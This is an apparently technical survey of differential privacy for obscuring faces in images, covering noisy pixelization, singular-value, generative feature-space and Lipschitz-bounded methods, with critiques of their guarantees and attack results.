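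Fan also tested the method against a neural network trained to recognise obscured faces. The test used the AT&T database, which contains ten pictures of each of 40 people. The network was trained on eight obscured pictures of each person and tested on the remaining 80. It identified the person correctly in 77.5% of them at ε = 1, 43.75% at ε = 0.5 and 3.75% at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.5% by chance. In an earlier study, 96.25% of faces were recognised behind a plain mosaic with cells of the same size.

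The noise helps a great deal, but the formal guarantee does not explain why. Even at ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows an exponent of 62.5 for two faces that differ everywhere. It therefore caps the accuracy of naming one of 40 people at e^62.5/(e^62.5 + 39), which is practically 100%. Recognition fell almost to chance because the noise had a scale of 159 grey levels, but an experiment was needed to show that this was enough.

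### Measuring distance by singular values

Fan later called the 2018 definition "overly strong" because it led to poor images. The definition treats all changes to 16 pixels alike, whether the pixels shift by one grey level or from black to white. *Practical Image Obfuscation with Provable Privacy* (Fan, 2019) therefore uses metric privacy, with a distance meant to reflect visual similarity.

The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a picture as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern combines one profile down the picture with one across it, and a singular value gives its strength. In matrix form, the picture is I = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the profiles and Σ holds the strengths. *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation* (Reilly and Fan, 2021) describes how the phone keeps the i largest singular values, adds Laplace noise to them for Euclidean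 distance in i dimensions, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the picture with the original U and V.

The distance between two pictures is then the Euclidean distance between their lists of i singular values. It is never larger than the L2 pixel distance, and it is much smaller for some harmless changes. For example, shifting a picture sideways so that the columns leaving one side reappear on the other does not change its singular values, so the distance is zero. But the distance is also zero if the columns are shuffled at random, which makes a face unrecognisable, so a small distance does not always mean that two pictures look alike.

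A more serious problem is that the method adds no noise to U and V. A portrait and its mirror image are at distance zero, so every output should be equally likely for both, but an observer can usually tell the noisy portrait from the noisy mirror image. The guarantee covers only the singular values, as if the patterns in U and V were already public, and much of what distinguishes one face from another may lie in those patterns. For the released picture as a whole, the guarantee fails for every finite ε.

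The effect of the noise also depends on the brightness scale. With four singular values and ε = 0.1, the noise has an average length of 40. A uniformly mid-grey picture of 92 × 112 pixels has a single non-zero singular value. That value is about 12,900 if brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the noise hardly matters, but it is only about 51, not much more than the noise, if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

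### When the same ε gives different recognition rates

Reilly and Fan compared the two methods on the AT&T faces, again with a network trained on obscured pictures. At ε = 0.1, the network recognised 10% of faces after noisy pixelization and 58% after the singular-value method. At ε = 10, it recognised 81% after pixelization and 60% after the singular-value method. The singular-value results barely changed between these settings, probably because losing all but four patterns limited recognition and the remaining patterns had no noise.

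These two values of ε are based on different distances, so we shouldn't expect them to match. The ranking also depends on the test. *DP-Shield* (Saleem, Reilly and Fan, 2022) used a standard face recognition network and 1,000 people from each of two much larger face collections. For values of ε up to 5, the singular-value method produced better pictures than pixelization, but also higher recognition rates.

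Recognition rates can differ even when the guarantee is identical. *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (Fan, 2019) compared noisy pixelization with a variant that uses 4 × 4 cells and blurs the result after adding noise, both at m = 16 and ε = 1. The trained network recognised 77.5% of faces after pixelization and 17.5% after the blurred variant. The variant's smaller cells required 16 times as much noise, with a scale of 255 grey levels instead of 16, and blurring did not restore the faces.

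Post-processing can also help an attacker without weakening the guarantee. Reilly and Fan tested a method called Snow, which turns a random share of pixels grey. When it left 80% of the pixels unchanged, an iris recognition program matched 10% of the obscured eyes to the right person. After a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, the program matched 77%. The guarantee still holds because it limits what any attacker can do, and the program's result without the filter was far below that limit.

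Noisy pixelization seems to withstand such repairs better. *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022) adds a denoising step to make the pictures more useful to a classifier. Citing this work, Fan reports that the faces were still difficult to recognise afterwards.

### Region-adaptive pixelization

*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) uses small cells for people and large cells for the background. The method first divides the picture into cells of b × b pixels, then splits each cell that mostly covers a person into n × n smaller ones. It adds noise suited to each cell's size, so the same ε and m apply throughout the picture.

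Liu tested recognition on 100 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each person had one clear reference picture and one query picture. A face recognition network called ArcFace, which had not trained on obscured pictures, looked for the reference closest to each query. It found the right person for 89% of unprotected queries. With m = 1 and ε = 5, the results depended heavily on the cells:

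| Large cell | Cell on the face | Noise scale, grey levels | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 12 × 12 | 3 × 3 | 5.7 | 57% |

All three rows have the same formal guarantee, yet the recognition rate varies from 2% to 57% and is highest where there is the most noise. With 16 × 16 cells on the face, the noise is too small to see, so the mosaic alone prevents the network from recognizing the face. The guarantee contributes very little here, because with m = 1 and ε = 5 it allows an exponent of 50,000 for two faces that differ in 10,000 pixels. Liu chose these weak settings because stronger noise would have reduced every recognition rate to about 1% and hidden the effect of the cells.

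The 2% may also reflect the attacker more than the picture. ArcFace had not been trained on mosaics, whereas the network that reached 96.25% on the AT&T faces had been trained on mosaics with cells of the same size. The two tests used different pictures and different numbers of people, but an attacker trained on mosaics would probably do much better on Liu's pictures too.

Another experiment tested whether a person's outline remains visible. Liu obscured portraits with b = 32, n = 8, m = 32 and ε = 0.5, then used a standard program to separate the person from the background. The region the program identified and the person's true region overlapped in 94.9% of their combined area, compared with 95.7% for the original portraits.

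Liu interprets this as evidence that the method preserves structure. However, the noise on the person has a scale of 1,020 grey levels, so almost 90% of the cells covering the person come out pure black or pure white. The noise on the background has a scale of only 16, so the person appears as a speckled shape on a smooth mosaic. The shape comes from the mask that sets where the method uses small cells, and Liu derived this mask from the person's true outline. The program probably recovered the mask rather than anything that survived the noise.

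Liu's proof treats the mask as fixed, but in use the mask comes from the private picture and receives no noise. A small change to the picture could therefore change the mask and the visible layout of the cells. The guarantee covers the brightness inside the cells but not the person's silhouette. Liu acknowledges that differential privacy does not ensure "full perceptual anonymity" and that body contours may still allow recognition.

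### Blurring, mosaics and noise compared

In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) studied how to publish photographs for training computer vision models without exposing faces or licence plates. They compared Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of those around it, with pixelization, noisy pixelization and a plain black box. They considered it unethical to identify real people from obscured faces, so they tested their attacks on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates instead.

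One attack tries to reverse the obfuscation. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it until blurring the result reproduces the published picture. A network trained on clear digits then reads the reconstruction. The other attack trains a new classifier on labelled digits that someone has obscured in the same way. For handwritten digits, the shares read correctly were:

| Method | Before reversal | After reversal | Classifier trained on obscured digits |
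|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, small radius | 48% | 80% | 98% |
| Blur, large radius | 13% | 59% | 96% |
| Mosaic, 4 × 4 blocks in all | 24% | 23% | 84% |
| Noisy mosaic, 4 × 4 blocks in all | 28% | 24% | 81% |
| Mosaic, one block | 6% | 6% | 22% |
| Noisy mosaic, one block | 9% | 4% | 22% |

Blur can be reversed because it spreads information over neighbouring pixels without discarding much of it. On licence plates, reversal raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88%. A mosaic does discard information. Many different originals produce the same mosaic, so the reversal attack cannot determine which one it came from.

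But an attacker can recognise a digit without reconstructing it. For handwritten digits under a 4 × 4 mosaic, accuracy was 23% after attempted reversal and 84% with a trained classifier. House numbers were harder to recognise. The trained classifier reached 55% on them with the same mosaic and 24% when there were only 2 × 2 blocks. Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the handwritten digits being unusually clean.

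Noise made little difference, as the table shows. It was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the paper gives no ε for it. If two pictures differ by 0.1 in all 16 block averages, they are ten standard deviations apart, and an observer could distinguish them practically every time.

The obscured pictures were still useful for training, partly because only the faces changed. A standard image classifier reached 75.9% accuracy after training on untouched photographs, 75.3% with noisy mosaics over the faces and 75.1% with black boxes. A publisher of training images can therefore remove faces completely with very little loss of accuracy, but someone sending a portrait for age estimation cannot, because the estimate depends on the face.

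### A guarantee that depends on the data

Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that requiring any two faces to be indistinguishable is too strict for publishing images. They propose a form of profile-based privacy, in which a profile is the distribution of all pictures of one person, across different angles and lighting. After obfuscation, the Rényi divergence between each person's distribution and those of at least N other people should be below a set limit.

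This matches the concern about identity much better than a count of changed pixels. Two siblings may already have similar profiles, so one is easy to hide among the other's pictures, while a person who looks unlike everyone else needs more protection. Comparing profiles also explains why blur offers no protection in theory. A blur computed with perfect precision is reversible, so it leaves the divergence between any two profiles unchanged, whereas a mosaic can reduce it.

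However, the guarantee depends on who is in the collection and how their pictures vary. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that no guarantee can hold for every dataset. Their experiments measure how successful attacks are, not how many people each person is hidden among. A sender who has only one photograph would have to trust someone else's estimate of the relevant distributions.

They do offer a general bound for mosaics with Gaussian noise. The Rényi divergence of order α between two obscured profiles is at most αW²/σ², where W is the L2-Wasserstein distance between the original profiles. W is the root-mean-square distance between paired pictures from the two profiles, using the pairing that makes this distance smallest.

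However, this bound as stated can fail when a profile contains a rare, unusual picture. Suppose two people send the same 784-pixel picture, except that one of them sends a version 0.4 brighter once in a million times. With a one-block mosaic, σ = 0.04 and α = 2, the bound is 0.16, but the actual divergence is about 72. The rare picture hardly affects the Wasserstein distance, which averages over pictures, but it dominates the Rényi divergence.

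*Privacy Blur* and Liu's paper agree that cell size strongly affects recognition, often more than the noise does. Neither supports using ε alone to predict how often an attacker will succeed. Liu keeps the formal guarantee and adjusts the cells, while Mahloujifar and colleagues want a definition that refers to the people in the pictures.

### The case for pixel distances

Pixel metrics still have practical advantages. They don't depend on a model that would have to be trained first and might measure distance unpredictably on an unfamiliar kind of picture. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* notes that pixel noise can protect any image directly. Processing is also fast. Fan's program took 66 milliseconds for a 1920 × 1080 pixel picture, and Liu's version took about 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

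The strongest argument for measuring distance in pixels is that anyone can check what the guarantee means. The sensitivity 255m/b² follows from a few lines of arithmetic, and people can count pixels. Someone who wants to protect a tattoo of 300 pixels can set m to 300 and know that the guarantee covers any change to at most 300 pixels.

Such checks can also expose mistakes. When the cells do not fit the picture exactly, Liu's method fills the incomplete ones by mirroring pixels from the border. A mirrored pixel can count twice in its cell's average, or four times in a corner. Changing m of these pixels moves the average by two or four times the assumed amount, so the true ε can be larger than stated by the same factor. Choosing cells that divide the picture evenly, which Liu recommends for speed, avoids the problem.

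A pixel-level guarantee may protect the wrong thing, even though anyone can check it. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* points out that pixel noise does not target identity or any other particular trait. The noise degrades those traits along with everything else in the picture. The paper therefore applies most of its noise to the internal representation of a generative model.

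## What is protected when distance is measured in a learned feature space?

In 2021 several research groups tried to make the noise obscure identity specifically by measuring distance between learned representations instead of pixels. A learned representation is a vector of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from an image. The phone adds noise to this vector, and a generative model turns the noisy vector into a new picture, usually a realistic face that shares some traits with the original.

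### Encode, add noise, decode

Write g for the encoder, H for the noise and G for the decoder, the generative model that draws the new picture. Suppose H satisfies metric differential privacy with ε per unit of Euclidean distance between vectors, as Euclidean Laplace noise does. Decoding is post-processing, so the bound for the noisy vector carries over to the new picture. For any set S of output pictures,

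Pr[G(H(g(x))) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·‖g(x) − g(x′)‖) · Pr[G(H(g(x′))) ∈ S].

The released picture therefore satisfies metric differential privacy for the induced distance d_g(x,x′) = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖. This holds whether g is a well-trained face encoder or a network with random weights, as long as the same fixed g is used for all pictures. The choice of g still determines which pictures count as near. The designer doesn't have to know the encoder's sensitivity, because d_g measures distance after the encoding.

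Many systems obtain the vector by GAN inversion. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Inversion searches for the vector from which the generator best reproduces a given photograph. A search that starts from a random point may return different vectors for the same photograph, so the starting point must be fixed for d_g to give each pair of photographs a single distance.

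Decoding the noisy vector counts as post-processing only if the decoder receives nothing else from the private picture. Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation*, studied diffusion models that break this condition. These models, which draw pictures by removing noise step by step, also received the edges or depth map of the original photograph. The new pictures looked very different to people, but a network trained to compare edge patterns could pick the right person out of a pool of candidates.

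### What the encoder brings together and what it separates

Suppose an encoder produces the following feature distances, and ε is 0.5 per unit:

| Pair of pictures | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face with and without a scar that the encoder ignores | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| One face in normal and brighter light | 10 | 0.4 | 1.22 |
| Two people of the same age | 12 | 4 | 7.4 |
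| Two frames of a burst that the encoder happens to separate | 0.2 | 12 | 403 |

If two pictures differ only by a scar and the encoder gives both the same vector, the scar is perfectly hidden, because no attacker can do better than guess which picture was used. A designer can use this deliberately, for instance by choosing an encoder that ignores the background. The recipient also loses whatever the encoder ignores, so an encoder that gives every picture the same vector hides everything and is useless.

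The burst frames get very little protection, although nobody could see the difference between them. If a small change to a picture moves its vector a long way, the guarantee allows an observer to detect that change almost with certainty. Such changes exist. *Face De-identification* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to hide identity in pictures, describes adversarial perturbations, which people cannot perceive but which make a network's predictions wrong.

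An encoder or decoder trained on private pictures can also leak them. For example, a decoder that has memorised a portrait could reproduce it from any vector, even pure noise. Decoding then does not count as post-processing with respect to that portrait, because the decoder's weights depend on it.

This problem arises in *Privacy-preserving Generative Framework Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The framework trains a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn together, on the private collection itself. It then adds Euclidean Laplace noise to each picture's vector, decodes the noisy vector, and trains a classifier on the results. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.5, one classifier reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.4% after training on the originals. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 78.2% and 91.2%.

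Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder is vulnerable to membership inference if an attacker can access it, and they assume that no attacker can. This assumption does not fix the proof, because the decoded images still depend on weights trained on the private collection. They also compare their ε of 0.5 with an ε of 8.65 for private training with DP-SGD and treat the smaller number as stronger privacy, although only their ε is measured per unit of feature distance.

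The argument for d_g also requires the same noise scale for every picture, but Yang and colleagues scale the noise by a standard deviation that the encoder produces. If that value differs between two pictures, the noise for one of them has heavier tails, and the ratio of output probabilities has no upper limit.

### PI-Net

*Perceptual Indistinguishability-Net (PI-Net)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the perceptual distance between two faces as the Euclidean distance between their vectors in StyleGAN, a GAN that generates realistic faces. The paper calls a guarantee based on this distance "perceptual indistinguishability".

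PI-Net passes StyleGAN vectors through a further encoding network before adding noise, because traits are entangled in the original vectors. Noise that changes someone's apparent age may also remove their glasses. The encoding network is trained on triplets of faces, two with the same chosen attributes and one with different ones, to place the matching pair closer together than the mismatched pair. This makes a face more likely to land among others with the same attributes after noise is added.

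This is close to what someone needs when sending a photograph for age estimation. If age separates the clusters and identity varies within them, the distance exposes age and hides identity. Chen and colleagues trained PI-Net on 50,000 synthetic faces and tested it on CelebA, using up to four attributes: young, smiling, heavy makeup and high cheekbones. FaceNet, a face recognition network, identified more of the obscured faces when PI-Net preserved more attributes. Attributes help identify people, so even a well-designed distance cannot expose them without revealing some of the identity.

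PI-Net's pictures looked far better than those from pixel methods. Chen and colleagues compared the methods using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. At ε = 0.1, the distance was 61 for PI-Net, 333 for the singular-value method and 445 for noisy pixelization. A standard detector found a face in 99% of PI-Net's pictures, 11% of the singular-value pictures and none of the pixelized ones.

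The three values of ε refer to different distances. A picture's realism is also weak evidence that it retains anything of the original, because a good generator can produce a convincing face from almost any vector. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 made the noise ten times smaller but improved PI-Net's score only from 61 to 59 (lower is better).

The formal claim also has a gap. To express the guarantee in StyleGAN distance, Chen and colleagues need a limit on how much the encoding network can stretch distances. They propose clipping the difference between two encoded faces. But when the phone protects a photograph, it encodes only one face, so there is no difference to clip and the step cannot limit the network's stretching. They also call for a separate sensitivity for each attribute cluster. If the noise scale varies by cluster, the privacy loss between two faces in different clusters has no finite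 bound. With a single noise scale, PI-Net has a valid guarantee, but for distance between the encoding network's outputs rather than StyleGAN distance.

### DP-Image

*DP-Image* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger representation. Its encoder turns a face into 18 vectors of 512 numbers each, 9,216 in all, and a later version of StyleGAN generates the new face. Its definition requires local differential privacy, with the same e^ε for every pair of pictures. The method adds independent Laplace noise to each number, so the relevant distance is the Manhattan distance between representations.

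The noise scale should be the largest possible distance divided by ε. Liu and colleagues estimated that distance from 1,000 pictures in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality face images. The average pair was about 10,000 apart, and the furthest pair was 17,995 apart. They used noise scales between 0.2 and 1 because larger scales distorted the faces too much. A scale of 1 corresponds to ε = 17,995, and a scale of 0.25 corresponds to ε of about 72,000.

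Liu and colleagues tested the results with two face recognition systems, ArcFace and a commercial service from Microsoft. At a scale of 0.2 the systems still recognised most people correctly, but at a scale of 1 they mistook most for someone else. Liu and colleagues attribute the very large ε to a bound that is loose in high dimensions, and argue that changing the apparent identity takes much less noise than making all vectors indistinguishable.

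Their explanation is only partly right. Two similar faces in the paper are 2,998 apart. With a noise scale of 1, the logarithm of the probability ratio given the noisy vector averages at least 440 in favour of the true face, however the difference is spread over the 9,216 numbers. Someone who sees that vector would almost always pick the right face. Decoding may discard some of this evidence, but we can't tell how much from the failure of a standard recognition system.

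Liu and colleagues also note that some outputs are too distorted to use, and advise the sender to select among them without looking at the original. This selection can still weaken the privacy guarantee. If the phone redraws the noise until a picture passes a fixed quality test, the chance of passing may depend on the original. That chance can differ between two faces by the full permitted factor, which doubles the exponent in the guarantee for the released picture.

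### A distance between 0 and 1

The third system of 2021, in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, uses a network that generates a face from an identity label. An early layer turns the label into facial features, and the system adds noise to those features. To measure the distance between two faces, it divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range, then averages the results over all n features. The distance never exceeds 1 within the known ranges, so the output probabilities for the most different pair differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Laplace noise on each feature needs a scale of n times the feature's range, divided by ε.

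The tests used two sets of posed portraits, one of 67 people and the other of 68 after exclusions, with a VGGFace network as the attacker. The useful values of ε were in the hundreds, which the paper attributes to the averaging. It recommends judging the guarantee at short distances. At ε = 300, the probability of any given output can differ by a factor of at most about 20 between two faces 0.01 apart, but by a factor of up to about 10¹³ between faces 0.1 apart.

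The paper also tests two stronger attacks. In a parrot attack, the attacker trains the recognition network on obscured pictures. This helped when ε was above about 300, but below that the network did worse than one trained on clear portraits. The worse performance probably reflects unsuccessful training, since an attacker can always keep the better network. In a composition attack, two generators independently obscured pictures of the same 50 people, and the attacker combined evidence from both outputs. This helped only a little when ε was below 300.

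In all these tests, the people being protected had their portraits in the generator's training set. An observer who knows the training set therefore knows that the hidden person is one of 67 or 68 people, and the guarantee hides only which one. In *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation*, Li and Clifton (2021) explicitly assume the opposite, that the training pictures are public and do not include the person to be protected.

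### Identity vectors for avatars

Later work tried to separate identity from everything else. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality*, Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2025) aim to let people appear in shared virtual spaces as realistic figures that resemble them without revealing their faces. Their generators take an identity vector from a face encoder, along with context features for expression, pose and lighting. The AvatarLDP method scales the identity vector to length 1 and replaces it with a random draw from a von Mises–Fisher distribution. Distance is the angle between two identity vectors.

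The main attack compares an obscured picture from CelebA with reference pictures of 1,000 people. Two networks measured whether the apparent gender and expression survived. With SimSwap, a face-swapping generator, the results were:

| Identity vector | Matched to the right person | Same gender | Same expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.5% | 91.1% | 74.1% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 200 | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.6% |
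| AvatarLDP, ε = 50 | 23.6% | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 1 | 14.2% | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| Completely random | 14.5% | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| Rotated by 150° | 1.3% | 87.7% | 71.6% |

A completely random identity vector contains no information about the person, yet the attacker still found the right person 14.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The identifying information must have come through the context features, which receive no noise. Wilson and colleagues attribute this leakage to imperfect separation of identity from context. When they used a 3D avatar generator instead, the rate with random identity vectors fell to 2% among 256 people.

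The guarantee therefore applies only to the identity vector. Under metric differential privacy, two pictures are infinitely far apart unless they have the same context features. The same is true of a DP-Image variant that adds noise to the first seven of its 18 vectors, and of the generator in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* when it passes on gender or expression unchanged. An infinite distance is reasonable for a trait that the sender is willing to reveal, such as a smile, but it is a mistake if the supposedly harmless features also identify the sender.

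At ε = 1, the AvatarLDP results match those for a random vector on every measure. The noise has removed nearly all the information from the identity vector, so any remaining likeness also comes from the context.

The last row of the table uses AvatarRotation, which turns the identity vector by a fixed angle in a random direction. This method has no finite ε, because an output at exactly 150° from one identity vector is impossible for most others. Its rate of 1.3% therefore comes without a metric privacy guarantee, although it looks like the best protection in the table. The rotation may also be easy to undo. Wilson and colleagues warn that a turn of 180° can be reversed exactly. After a turn of 150°, the opposite of the rotated vector is only 30° from the original, while unrelated vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An attacker who knows the angle and obtains the rotated vector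 could flip it and search again.

### Clipping the features to a bounded range

Feature distances may have no upper limit, in which case a metric guarantee does not imply local differential privacy. Clipping creates a limit by replacing any feature outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. If feature j then lies between a_j and b_j, no two vectors are further apart than

D = √(Σ_j (b_j − a_j)²),

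and the local parameter is again ε·D. For 512 features between −1 and 1, D is 45.3, so ε = 0.5 per unit gives a local parameter of 22.6.

Clipping can be part of the encoder. It never increases the distance between two vectors, so the metric guarantee still holds. To limit D, clipping has to happen before noise is added. Clipping the noisy vector afterwards is only post-processing, and it keeps the decoder's input plausible.

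Li and Clifton explain that scaling noise to the maximum observed in a sample is not enough, because someone with an unusual face, or standing on their head, could produce a vector outside the sample's range. They therefore take each feature's range from 3,500 public pictures and clip the feature values of new pictures to it. Clipping makes the output less faithful for unusual inputs. For example, a photograph of a dog came out as a distorted human face.

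The paper's printed algorithm multiplies each feature's noise scale by the feature's weight when it should divide by it. The weights add up to 1 and set each feature's share of ε, so a feature with a smaller weight should get more noise. With 100 equally weighted features, implementing the formula as printed gives an ε 10,000 times the stated value.

*Enhancing Image Privacy in Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels leveraging Differential Privacy* (2024) also relies on clipping, with a single range that covers the middle 99% of all feature values. Cao and colleagues list PI-Net, DP-Image and the generator with identity labels under one heading, as methods with a differential privacy guarantee. The systems in fact limit their features in different ways, and not all of them support a local guarantee:

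| Source | Distance | How it limits the range | Local guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Clifton | Weighted Manhattan | Clips every feature | Yes, with the corrected noise scale |
| *Enhancing Image Privacy in Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels leveraging Differential Privacy* | Euclidean | Clips to the middle 99% of values | Possible, if it clips new pictures too |
| *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* | Average of scaled differences | Uses the known range of each feature | Yes, for faces within those ranges |
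| Wilson and colleagues | Angle | Scales every vector to length 1 | For the identity vector only, at 2ε |
| Liu and colleagues | Manhattan | Takes the largest distance in a sample | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Euclidean | Clips differences between pairs | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Euclidean | Assumes a spread of three standard deviations | No |

A valid local guarantee can still be too weak to matter. Li and Clifton show pictures at values of ε from 1 to 5,000 and find the pictures not very useful, so most of their examples use even larger values. They defend this for settings where the person could be any of thousands on a campus. But at ε = 23, the upper bound on guessing accuracy would allow an attacker to identify one person among all eight billion people alive more than half the time, so at larger values the local guarantee alone provides no reassurance, however large the crowd.

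### Can anyone check a learned distance?

The argument for learned distances is that they can reflect the differences people care about. Brightening a room changes every pixel but need not change the features much, while a different face should change them a lot. Learned features can also reduce the number of dimensions that need noise, although a learned representation is not always small (DP-Image's has 9,216 numbers). *FedXDS* similarly argues that the usual definitions of adjacent inputs are too restrictive for image embeddings and that a metric suits them better.

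The main objection is that nobody can verify a distance measured in a learned feature space. Someone whose tattoo appears in an image can no longer check the distance by counting pixels, and has to trust a network whose mistakes no one can list. Chen and colleagues themselves note that perceptual distance has no standard definition.

The evidence that feature distance tracks appearance is thin. Liu and colleagues compared the distances among 20 faces with the Microsoft service's confidence that two faces belong to the same person, and reported a strong correlation. Yet the highest confidence for any two different people, 31%, went to a pair 14,446 apart, far more than the average distance, while a pair only 8,336 apart scored 22%. Even a strong correlation allows exceptions, and those are the pairs for which a privacy guarantee matters most.

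Using a second network to check the first helps only to a degree. *Picture the Epsilon* treats face encoders as measuring tools, not ground truth. If a test proves that the encoded outputs violate a claimed guarantee, the pictures violate it too, but finding no violation does not show that the pictures are private. In experiments with artificial identity vectors, two of the paper's four methods gave a large ε even when all identities had the same output distribution. A valid lower bound on ε required choosing a classifier in advance and testing it on fresh data, and that bound was often zero.

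Part of the objection can be answered. The inequality holds for every encoder g, so it does not depend on trusting the encoder. If the designer publishes the network, anyone can compute d_g for the pairs that concern them, such as their own portrait with and without a scar, or portraits of two siblings, and find the largest factor the inequality allows. The tattoo's owner could do this with a photograph and a copy with the tattoo edited out. Clipping also limits this factor for every pair, including those on which the encoder is badly wrong.

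These replies make a learned distance usable as a stated policy about which differences to hide, but not as a reliable measure of how hard a face is to recognise. A check on chosen pairs cannot rule out that the encoder places two other, nearly identical pictures far apart. Clipping limits that distance, but usually too loosely to help. To rule out such pairs in advance, the designer has to prove a bound on how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

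## Can the guarantee be carried through a neural network encoder?

Suppose the sender wants a guarantee in pixel distance, but the phone releases an encoder's output. As with any function of the picture, the noise must be scaled to the encoder's sensitivity, which for a neural network is called its Lipschitz constant, L. Finding a useful L for a network with millions of weights is hard.

Testing whether an encoder leaks by attacking it is simpler than proving a guarantee, but riskier, as InstaHide shows. InstaHide, which came second for the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, hides training images by blending each with several others and flipping the signs of random pixels. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) undid the sign flips by taking absolute values, trained a network to recognise when two blends shared an image, and then solved for the images.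 From 5,000 blends they recovered near-perfect copies of all 100 private images in the InstaHide team's public challenge, and they found that the attack became stronger when more images were blended together.

### One bound for every picture

A global Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs of pictures. It is usually computed by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the bounds for individual layers. A linear layer stretches Euclidean distance by at most a factor of its largest singular value. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches distances.

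Products of this kind are safe but often very loose. Ten layers that can each double a distance have a combined bound of 1,024. The true constant may be far lower, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most. If the true constant is 5, the phone adds about 200 times as much noise as necessary. For a vector of eight numbers at ε = 0.5 per unit, the average noise length would be over 16,000 instead of 80.

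Lecuyer and colleagues also report that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs, does not seem to fit this analysis. They recommend adding noise early in the network, where the bound is easy to calculate. This suits their goal of stopping small changes to a picture from altering a prediction. A phone that follows this advice adds noise while the picture still consists of many numbers. If it waits until the network has reduced the picture to a few numbers, it has to rely on a looser bound.

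Training can also raise a network's sensitivity past its bound, because when the noise is fixed, the network can learn to produce larger features until the noise hardly matters. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by keeping the weights of the layers before the noise constrained throughout training.

*Inference Privacy* starts instead from networks whose design keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. It compares them with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The constant of an ordinary ResNet-18 was too large for noise on the output to be practical, so that network gets noise on the picture. The guarantee is radius-limited, with δ = 0.00001:

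| Network | Where the noise goes | Accuracy with almost no noise | Accuracy at ε = 1 within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Picture | 95.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-18, retrained on noisy pictures | Picture | 93.3% | 67.3% |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Picture | 71.6% | 12.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Output | 71.6% | 60.6% |

In every row, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 0.48. This noise has a length of about 27 across the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 1.5 across ten class scores, so the 1-Lipschitz network loses little accuracy from output noise. However, it starts more than 20 percentage points behind ResNet-18, and at these settings it is still behind the retrained version. It overtakes that version when the guarantee requires more noise, reaching 43.9% against 36.2% at ε = 1 and the largest radius tested, and 15.5% against 12.8% at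 ε = 0.1 within distance 0.1.

The protected distance is also very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, two pictures 0.1 apart can differ by less than half a grey level in every value. Adding noise to the class scores also requires the phone to run the whole classifier, which leaves little computation for the server. *Inference Privacy* suggests, as future work, a hybrid that makes only the first part of the network 1-Lipschitz and adds the noise in the middle.

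Lecuyer and colleagues state the Gaussian noise formula, σ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ))·LR/ε for a radius of R, only for ε up to 1, but *Inference Privacy* also uses it at ε = 10. At that ε, setting δ to 0.00001 in the formula gives a true δ of about 0.000023. *FedXDS* uses the same formula at ε = 20 by default, where the same setting would give a true δ of about 0.0015, even for pictures only one unit apart.

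*FedXDS* claims a bound of e^(ε·d) plus the same δ for every pair of pictures, but the problem with this claim grows with distance. Under Gaussian noise, the average log-ratio is d²/(2σ²), which grows faster than the permitted exponent, εd. At these settings, it exceeds εd once two pictures are more than about 2.3 apart, so the claim cannot hold for distant pairs with any small δ.

### When the encoder has no Lipschitz constant

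*FedXDS* also shows how easily a bound can fail even before the network's layers are considered. The method lets organisations in federated learning share noisy pictures. A trained classifier scores how much each pixel matters to its prediction, and the less important pixels are set to zero before noise is added. The proof that the sensitivity is at most 1 relies on the claim that deleting pixels cannot increase the distance between two pictures.

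Masking cannot increase the distance between two pictures if both lose the same pixels, but the method calculates each mask from the private picture. Suppose two pixels with brightness 0.9 have almost equal scores, and only one of them can stay. A change of 0.001 to the picture may reverse their order and swap which one stays. The masked picture then moves by 1.27, more than 1,000 times as far as the original. Because the change that triggers the swap can be arbitrarily small, the masking step has no finite Lipschitz constant.

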